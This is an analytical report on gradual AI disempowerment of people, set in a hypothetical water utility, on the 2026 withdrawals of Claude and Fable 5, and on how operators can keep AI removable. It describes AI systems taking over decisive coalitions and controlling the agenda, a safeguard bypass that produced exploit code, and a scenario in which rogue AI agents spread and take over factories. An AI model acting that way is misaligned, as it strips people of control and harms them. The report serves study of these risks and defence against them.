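The number and size of the coalitions stay the same throughout, but their membership changes, so an observer who tracked only number and size would miss the change. With two AI systems on the committee, the people can still decide by themselves, but only if all three agree. With three AI systems, the people can no longer decide anything by themselves, while the AI systems can.

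Moon and Boudreaux call this mechanism AI enfranchisement. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the utility cut its committee to three people, any two could settle a decision. The last is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide. Five people might still hold all the votes while an AI system chose which two of 20 plans they saw. A count of their votes alone would show no change, even though the system had discarded 18 plans by itself.

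To use the model, an analyst has to identify separate decisions and say who has a real part in each. This is easy for a committee with a list of members but much harder for an engineer who approves 40 requests a day out of habit. Formally, she can block any of them, so she belongs to every decisive coalition, but in practice the AI system may be deciding alone.

The model's end state is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Moon and Boudreaux treat it as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far away it is. A company whose owner personally makes every decision would also fit this description, so the structure shows only that power is concentrated. Determining whether AI holds that power requires knowing who is in the coalition.

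The reasons for expecting the end state to be permanent also come from outside the mathematics. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, and that removing them from so many decisions would be costly and complex. He adds that people might no longer have the skills to take over. His argument therefore depends partly on the kind of skill loss Bainbridge described. The coalition counts cannot show whether any of this would happen, and the main findings Moon and Boudreaux list concern the model's structure and do not estimate how far a real institution has moved.

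Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between how much influence people have at a given time and how likely they are to lose it permanently. When nobody on the night shift can run the pumps, a utility's staff have little influence, but they will recover it when the engineer arrives in the morning. At a utility whose last two experts are about to retire, people still run everything, but the chance of a lasting loss is high. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence or temporary delegation as a permanent loss, and people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action.

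Boudreaux suggests watching trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate is ambiguous, because the recommendations may have improved. It would be worrying if the engineer at the utility overrode fewer schedules and also missed more of the deliberately bad ones in her tests.

For critical infrastructure and other high-stakes fields, Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. In the committee example, a rule requiring at least one all-human minimal coalition would allow two AI members but not a third. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

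### Owners, voters and helpful AI

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called the case for gradual disempowerment one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected ownership of AI to be spread widely, since people were already copying a leading Chinese model cheaply. He also saw no reason to think that AI systems would band together against humans, and thought that Chinese and American systems, for example, were unlikely to cooperate much. He considered lasting checks and balances more likely.

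The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered each point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agreed that no single body was ever in control, but argued that human preferences have shaped events because power depended on human cooperation. When institutions failed people badly enough, people could change or replace them. He argued that ownership would not preserve this influence, because owners who insisted on approving every decision would lose out, like the cautious investment firm in Sabien's example. He added that the argument never relied on AI systems working together, and that in his view competition between them makes things worse because it forces every owner to hand over more control.

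Mowshowitz is right that Cowen's point about collusion misses the argument, but his reply about ownership is weaker for a water utility, which faces less competition. The utility's owners or regulator could insist for decades that humans make the decisions, but they would need people who can carry those decisions out. If a city council ordered the utility to run its pumps by hand and no one there knew how, the council would have the legal authority to give the order, but the utility could not carry it out.

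Voters and regulators could also use AI to strengthen their position. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* lists this among the reasons to think the problem is less pressing, since advanced AI might help people deal with it if the AI did not cause some other disaster first. A utility commission with five engineers could have an AI system check every pump schedule in the state, which it could not do by hand. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his personal agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations.

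Such help works as long as the people receiving it can judge it. If the commission's engineers cannot tell whether the checking system is right, they depend on it just as the utility depends on the scheduler. Mowshowitz thinks asking a trustworthy, highly capable AI how to prevent disempowerment could work, but worries that people will take irreversible steps before such a system exists.

### How to test the argument

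80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is. Part of the difficulty is that every large economy has needed human labour, so people have never seen the effect described in the second step disappear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though critical, accepts a version of this point about culture. Until now, cultures have had to keep their members alive and economically productive, but they would no longer have to if AI made human labour obsolete.

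Governments funded mainly by oil revenue come closest to a test, because they need less from taxpayers. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil money itself makes governments less answerable to citizens. Mowshowitz endorses Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He gives more weight to people's ability to strike, rebel or withdraw their work.

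The table separates the claims by the kind of support they have, and gives a finding that would count against each.

| Claim | Support | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who use AI regularly perform worse without it | Measured in colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, without random assignment | A randomised trial in which experts keep their earlier performance |
| Very accurate AI erodes shared knowledge | Modelled by Acemoglu and colleagues | Professions that adopt such AI and keep adding to their own knowledge |
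| Changes in decisive coalitions reveal a loss of human agency | Modelled by Moon and Boudreaux | Institutions with few all-human coalitions that people still redirect easily |
| Institutions neglect people whose work they no longer need | Conjecture by Kulveit and colleagues, with historical comparisons | States that need little from their citizens and serve them equally well |
| People could not recover their influence afterwards | Conjecture | Organisations that rebuild human control after many years without it |

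The first claim is the easiest to test in infrastructure. A utility could have its engineers write schedules for the same 50 past days before it installs the AI system and again a year later. The last claim may be impossible to test at the scale of a whole society, because a society that had permanently lost its influence could not repeat the experiment.

People also disagree about whether losing influence would be so bad. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with people living well in a society that benevolent AI runs for them. The water utility might supply cheap, clean and reliable water for 20 years after the last person who could run its pumps retired. Residents would discover the loss when they wanted something different, such as sending less water to a data centre during a drought, and found that nobody could change the system's priorities.

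## What happened when models were withdrawn in 2026

The US government forced two withdrawals of Anthropic's models in 2026. In February it ordered the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to stop using Claude within six months. The department announced in October that it had stopped. In June another order led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them, and most customers did not regain access until 1 July. Neither case involved a water or power company, but they are among the few public examples of organisations having to remove an advanced AI system.

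### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m. By March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports.

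In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons for keeping the two bans. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

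The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Officials also argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to either ban.

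In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. An infrastructure operator might have the same worry. A water utility dealing with a burst main would not want to ask its AI supplier whether the terms of use allowed an emergency schedule.

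Michael's fear of remote interference turned out to have much less basis. Anthropic gave the court evidence that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after deployment, and the government did not rebut it. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the contract.

### An order with six months to comply

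On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that the government did not need the technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months "to allow for a seamless transition".

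Several civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform the same day, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, although the department had already decided to disable Claude. These agencies may have gone only a few weeks without it. A preliminary injunction from the California court took effect on 2 April and allowed 17 agencies to use Claude again, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

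The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered military commanders in a memo to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 2 September. CBS News dates the memo to 6 March, and the California court dates it to 5 March. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. According to an appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the removal was to happen "as soon as practical", with 180 days as the limit.

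Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work directly supporting national security operations where "no viable alternative exists", and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. So the units that depended most on Claude could apply to keep it longest, even though the memo called it an unacceptable risk in every system.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, so the Pentagon had to start removing Claude during a war. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that the model mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days.

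Anthropic argued in court that the government contradicted itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Officials may have required continued supply because they thought the risk was much smaller than they said, or because they thought stopping immediately during a war would be worse than the harm they feared.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, did not believe the government feared sabotage. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon could reply that the restrictions were the risk and that a contract without them would have removed it, but this would not explain Michael's warnings about hidden backdoors.

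### What the removal involved

The move soon caused practical problems, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software. Developers had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data, and expected to lose them when they changed models. Palantir would have to replace Claude in its Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and rebuild parts of the software because Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Some staff went back to querying large datasets in Microsoft Excel.

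Staff could also delay the removal of Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or make it easy to return to Claude, and preparing for a quick return could slow the removal.

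Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon announced that it had finished after 220 days, a little over seven months. That was 39 days after the six-month deadline and about 33 days after the memo's deadline.

His estimate may have been too high, since it came from one contractor and covered systems in general. The Pentagon may also have shortened its own approval process, since it could decide how much testing a replacement needed. The water utility could not do the same if an outside regulator had to approve its return to manual scheduling, so the Pentagon's seven months may be a poor guide to how long a utility would take.

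Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 10 September Michael said "about 90%" of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. At the average pace up to then, the last 10% would have taken about 22 days, so finishing in early October was plausible. But the hardest systems often come last, and his figure is difficult to check because he did not define what he was counting.

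Michael also said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. However, one contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had argued for the removal, and contractors had invested time in Claude, so neither side was neutral. Results from testing the models on the same military tasks would be better evidence, but the Pentagon has not released any.

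### Whether Maven had moved

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. But people familiar with the matter, including contractors and former defence officials, told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before. Several of them said Claude was part of Maven. The department's uses of Claude included intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished.

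Maven organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. According to the BBC's sources, it then passed data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, said that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly, and that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

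Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have changed Maven's main model months earlier while some units kept older workflows that used Claude. The recent use might also have been mostly outside Maven, since the BBC does not give a date for each use its sources described. The sources' information may instead have been out of date, as some had left government. Michael had a reason to present the removal as nearly complete.

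Logs of each system's requests to Claude would be the most useful evidence. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven in spring, in September or after the BBC started asking questions. The water utility could avoid such a dispute by defining removal in advance, for example as 30 days with no requests to the old model from any system.

Michael's next public statement was narrower than the one from October. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his CNBC interview of 20 November, in which the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. His answer leaves room for other uses, though he was speaking live and may not have meant to suggest any.

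One possible exception is Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around April. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law at issue, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

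The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under that law while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

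The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes this as a broad reading of the 2018 law, under which a supplier can be a risk because its restrictions limit functions the government needs, even if the supplier means no harm.

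On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

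The 2018 designation therefore remained in force in late November, and contractors could not use Claude in the Pentagon work it covered, though they could use it for other customers. Hegseth had originally announced a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government conceded in court that the law in the California case allowed contractors to use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

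Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so the lawsuits were about the label and its effects on other companies. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for infrastructure operators. A utility that does work for the Pentagon might have to remove a model from that work because of a dispute over contract terms, even if the model has never made a mistake.

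The replacements for Claude also came with restrictions. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These restrictions sound similar to the two Anthropic refused to drop, but they could work very differently in practice depending on their exact wording and who enforces them. The government has meanwhile used supply-chain powers again, this time to restrict the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, Howard and Lerman (2026) describe the restrictions as a sign that these powers are becoming more important.

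### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

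Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that an order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The water utility could face a similar problem. If it had to keep its AI system away from one pumping station but could only disconnect all nine at once, it would lose the system at every station.

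The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It objected to recalling a product on such evidence and said that the same standard would stop almost all releases of leading models. These test results are Anthropic's own, and the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the order was necessary.

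On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures and more joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

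Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June might therefore have got different results in July under the same model name.

The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to an article in National Law Review. The article warns that companies could lose a service if their software automatically adopted the newest model. If the water utility's supplier had used such software, the utility might have started depending on Fable 5 on Tuesday without deciding to, then lost it on Friday evening. Companies could switch to Opus 4.8, which was unaffected, but some would first have to check their contracts,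 data rules and validation procedures.

### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | About 15 months | Three days |
| Who gave the order | The president and the defence secretary | The Commerce Department |
| Who could remove the model | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic |
| Notice | Six months | None |
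| Available substitutes | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, after new contracts and technical work | Opus 4.8 and other models already on sale |
| Who bore the cost | Pentagon staff, contractors and Anthropic | Customers and Anthropic |
| Result | Still excluded from covered work in late November | Back after 19 days, with a stricter filter |

The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer, which could explain the difference and would fit the argument that models get harder to replace as dependence on them grows. But nearly everything else in the table differs too. The Pentagon might have found another model just as hard to remove after three months if Palantir had built it into Maven from the start.

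The civilian agencies provide a better comparison because they received the same order about the same company on the same day. Several removed Claude within about a week, while the Pentagon took seven months. Many of the civilian agencies' instructions concerned websites or shared platforms where staff could open Claude, whereas Maven had workflows that other people relied on. This suggests that the time needed to remove a model depends more on how deeply an organisation has built it in than on how long the organisation has used it. But the civilian agencies may just have accepted more disruption, and the Pentagon was fighting a war.

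The two cases also differ in who controlled the removal. The Pentagon was the customer and set its own deadline, so it could allow exemptions and finish late. Fable 5's customers could do neither, because the model ran on computers they did not control. The hypothetical water utility is in the same position as those customers, since its AI system runs in a cloud provider's data centre. Even with a six-month plan for removing the system, it could lose access in a single evening.

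No public figure gives the total cost of either withdrawal. Pentagon staff lost tools and time, and Palantir had to rebuild software. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, although according to Freedom Bunker it listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. In June, Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest models, and customers who had already adopted them had to find alternatives. The Commerce Department bore little of this loss, so it had less reason than a customer to consider whether a narrower order would have been enough.

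Officials ordered both removals, and neither order was prompted by a malfunction at a customer. We can therefore learn little from them about whether an operator would choose to stop a faulty system it depended on. The manager at the water utility would have to make that choice on uncertain evidence, without anyone ordering her to act. Two cases involving one developer and one government are also too few to establish how long a removal typically takes.

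### One model replaced another

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies, and Fable 5's customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Both cases are evidence that an organisation can change its AI model, though sometimes slowly, but not that a service can do without advanced AI.

The Pentagon may have become more dependent on AI in general while it was becoming less dependent on Claude. An official with access to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for commercial models, told Vincent that he had banned his team from bringing him work they had not run through AI at least once. Having several suppliers would help if one of them failed or fell out with the government, but an analyst who no longer knew how to do the work without AI would still need at least one of them.

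Substitutes can also become unavailable at the same time. While Fable 5 was offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). One government order could cut the water utility off from several suppliers, just as one failed network link could disable all six of its fallbacks. In June customers could still use older models, but an order covering every general-purpose model would have forced them to rely on other methods.

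The Pentagon's return to Excel for some tasks was the nearest thing to a test of working without AI. The official who described the change to Reuters called it wasteful. The Reuters report doesn't compare the same queries done with Claude and by hand, so it doesn't show how much slower the work became or whether the answers got worse.

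## Keeping withdrawal possible

A water utility can find out whether it could run without its AI system before a fault or a government order forces it to. It first has to know which services rely on which model. Then it can choose a second supplier and build a fallback, a tested way to keep the service running without the AI system. Rehearsals show whether the fallback works, and the utility can use the problems it finds to decide what to ask for in its next contract.

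### Map the services and the models behind them

The map lists each service, the AI behind it, where that AI runs and what happens if it stops. The utility's first version might look like this.

| Service | AI it relies on | Where the AI runs | If the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump schedule | Model A | The supplier's cloud account | No schedule arrives for tomorrow |
| Electricity purchasing | None, but it reads the pump schedule | The utility's own server | The program buys power for the wrong hours |
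| Replies to customers | Model A, through another supplier | Another cloud account | Customers wait on the phone |
| Summaries of maintenance notes | Model B | A staff subscription | Staff read the notes themselves |
| Demand forecast | A narrow model | The utility's own server | The engineer uses last year's demand |

The pump scheduling and customer reply systems come from different suppliers but use the same model. If that model became unavailable, both would fail, and the reply system would be down when customers asked why their water pressure was low.

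Mapping which services depend on the model takes a few weeks of staff time, plus an update whenever a supplier changes something. Without a map, withdrawing the model could shut down services that nobody knew depended on it. The US health department started looking for what depended on Claude only after deciding to disable it. A utility can't count on a regulator to supply missing information, because the US AI sector has no formal arrangements for sharing it, according to ARI.

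To check the map of services that depend on the model, an auditor can compare it with network traffic and software invoices, which often reveal unlisted connections. Better still, engineers can block the model for an afternoon on a test copy of the network and see whether the services that stop match the map. If nobody has changed the map since the supplier's last update, it is probably out of date.

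### Keep a second supplier

A second supplier protects the utility if it loses one developer, product or cloud provider. The cheapest version is a signed contract, but the utility would still need weeks of testing before it could switch. For more money, the second supplier can receive the same tank levels and prices every day and produce a schedule for the engineer to compare with the one in use. The utility also has to maintain instructions for another model and give another company access to its data, which creates one more target for attackers.

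Suppose each supplier is unavailable for four days a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down together for about an hour a year (4 × 4 ÷ 365 days). If a shared cloud provider causes one of those four days, both will be down together for at least a day. The second supplier should therefore use a different model and a different cloud provider.

A second supplier that answers to a different government may also help. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. The US order against Fable 5 cut off customers outside the United States too. Another option is an open-weight model, which the utility can download and run on its own computers. Nobody can switch it off remotely, but the utility has to maintain and secure it.

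British utilities may have another reason to arrange this early. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* quotes Lord Holmes as saying that government amendments to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. A utility that waited for its first supplier to fail might need that clearance during an emergency.

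The best evidence that a second supplier could take over is the date it last produced a usable schedule. If the utility's engineer has never seen one, or the login has expired, the utility has a contract but no working backup.

### Keep a fallback that uses no advanced AI

A second supplier doesn't help if an order covers every general-purpose model, or if a network failure cuts the utility off from all of them. In those cases, the utility could fall back on the engineer's spreadsheet, a fixed timetable for each season, or float switches that start a pump when a tank runs low.

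The fallback doesn't have to match the AI system's performance. The utility could keep every tank nearly full until the system returns. This would protect water pressure and the firefighting reserve, but the electricity for pumping would cost more and staff would have to test more often for stale water. Government guidance quoted by Utility Dive sets a similar aim, that AI systems should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

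How long the fallback must last depends on what has gone wrong. A cloud outage may end in hours, whereas Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. Staff who can run the pumps by hand for a weekend on overtime could not do it for seven months. The plan should state how many days the staff can keep going and who would join them after that.

Staff are the main expense of keeping withdrawal possible. In the earlier example, the old software and enough night staff cost the utility $0.5m a year. The utility also needs copies of its settings that a faulty or hijacked system cannot alter. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* recommends protecting recovery data this way so that organisations can restore trusted systems quickly.

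Checking a fallback means tracing everything it depends on. A fallback spreadsheet may sit behind the same cloud login as the AI system, or take its demand figures from a forecast that the AI system now produces. A written procedure may name an engineer who has since retired.

### Rehearse on a schedule

The utility can work up to a full disconnection in stages:

1. Staff talk through a disconnection around a table and write down who decides and who calls whom.
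2. The engineer writes a schedule without seeing the AI system's version, and a colleague compares the two.
3. On a quiet weekday, the manager disconnects the AI system for the day while the supplier stands by.
4. She disconnects it one night without warning the shift, and leaves it off until morning.

The daytime disconnection might take place every three months and the surprise one every year. These rehearsals require overtime and waste some electricity, and a badly run one could itself cause an outage. But they reveal faded skills, forgotten links between systems and confusion about who has the authority to act.

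A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a fallback works. A fallback that fails half the time will pass four rehearsals in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that fails one time in five will pass twelve in a row about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The faults that staff find and repair are more informative than the number of passes. If the rehearsals always fall on mild spring days with the most experienced engineer on duty, and staff record only "completed" in the log, the utility has learned very little about how the fallback would perform on a bad night in August.

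Staff should also practise without phones or email. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that an AI-enabled attack on several sectors would degrade digital communications, and proposes a physical operations centre where federal, military, state and local officials can meet. The utility's equivalent might be radios and an agreed meeting place.

### Write exit terms into the contract

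If a rehearsal shows that moving to the second supplier takes three weeks, the utility needs at least three weeks' notice before the first supplier changes or withdraws the model. Its list of terms might be:

- notice of any change to the model, and the right to keep the tested version until the notice expires;
- the name of the underlying model and of the company that hosts it;
- a copy of past schedules, logs and instructions in a format that another supplier can use;
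- help with a move, at a price fixed in advance;
- the right to disconnect the system at any time without a penalty.

The supplier will charge for these rights and may refuse to grant them to a small utility. Utilities that use the same product would do better negotiating together.

Exit terms cover price rises, commercial disputes and the planned retirement of a model. They would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a supplier cannot promise to disobey a government order that takes effect immediately. A supplier also cannot pass on rights that the developer never gave it, so the utility should ask what the developer has promised the supplier.

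The utility can test the terms by asking for its data now, giving it to the second supplier and seeing whether that supplier can produce a usable schedule. It should also check that the penalties are large enough to deter the supplier from missing the notice period. If the penalty is only one month's fee, the supplier may prefer to pay it.

### What the measures are worth

All five measures lower the cost of stopping, which reached $12m in the earlier example. The table shows how much they might lower it, again using invented figures.

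| Part of the cost of stopping | Without the measures | With them | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost savings on electricity and labour | $1.0m | $1.0m | Nothing |
| Staff and tools to schedule pumps without the AI system | $3.0m | $0.5m | The fallback and rehearsals |
| Changes to other systems that use its schedules | $4.0m | $0.75m | The map, and a fallback for each linked system |
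| New tests and approvals | $1.5m | $0.25m | Advance approval of the manual procedure |
| Move to another supplier's system | $2.5m | $0.5m | The second supplier and exit terms |
| Total | $12.0m | $3.0m | |

For a harm of $100m, the highest risk the utility will tolerate falls from 12% to 3%. A manager who discovered a fault with a 5% risk would now disconnect the system.

Suppose the fallback costs $0.5m a year and the other measures cost $0.35m. If the utility has a 10% chance each year of having to withdraw the system, saving $9m on a withdrawal is worth $0.9m a year, barely more than the $0.85m the measures cost. The case for them is stronger if an unprepared withdrawal could leave a district without water. But the AI system saves only $1m a year, so the measures use up most of the gain, and a utility that works this out beforehand may decide not to buy the system.

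Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is more optimistic about the return on preparation. He expects accidents with AI to recur, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued of other complex technologies, and thinks that firms and countries prepared for them could end up ahead of those that won the race to develop AI. His four scenarios explore possible outcomes at different levels of cost, but do not measure what preparation has saved.

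Pendleton and colleagues point out that utilities have put off such costs before. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues propose remedies for federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to adopt, based on established ways of making new technology less risky. They argue that AI investment has enough momentum to cover the cost of resilience, at least while there is time.

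However, most of that investment goes to a handful of companies, while the utility pays the night staff. Unless suppliers agree to share the cost, the utility needs its regulator's permission to pass it on through water bills. In 2024, PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, recommended that CISA work with utility commissions to ensure investment in resilience. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

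### A government exercise

Governments would need their own versions of the map and the fallback. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Each group played senior officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

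All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such systems. They wanted to disconnect only the riskiest ones but did not know which those were. Without a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Such a list includes water but doesn't identify which pumps are vulnerable or who can switch them off.

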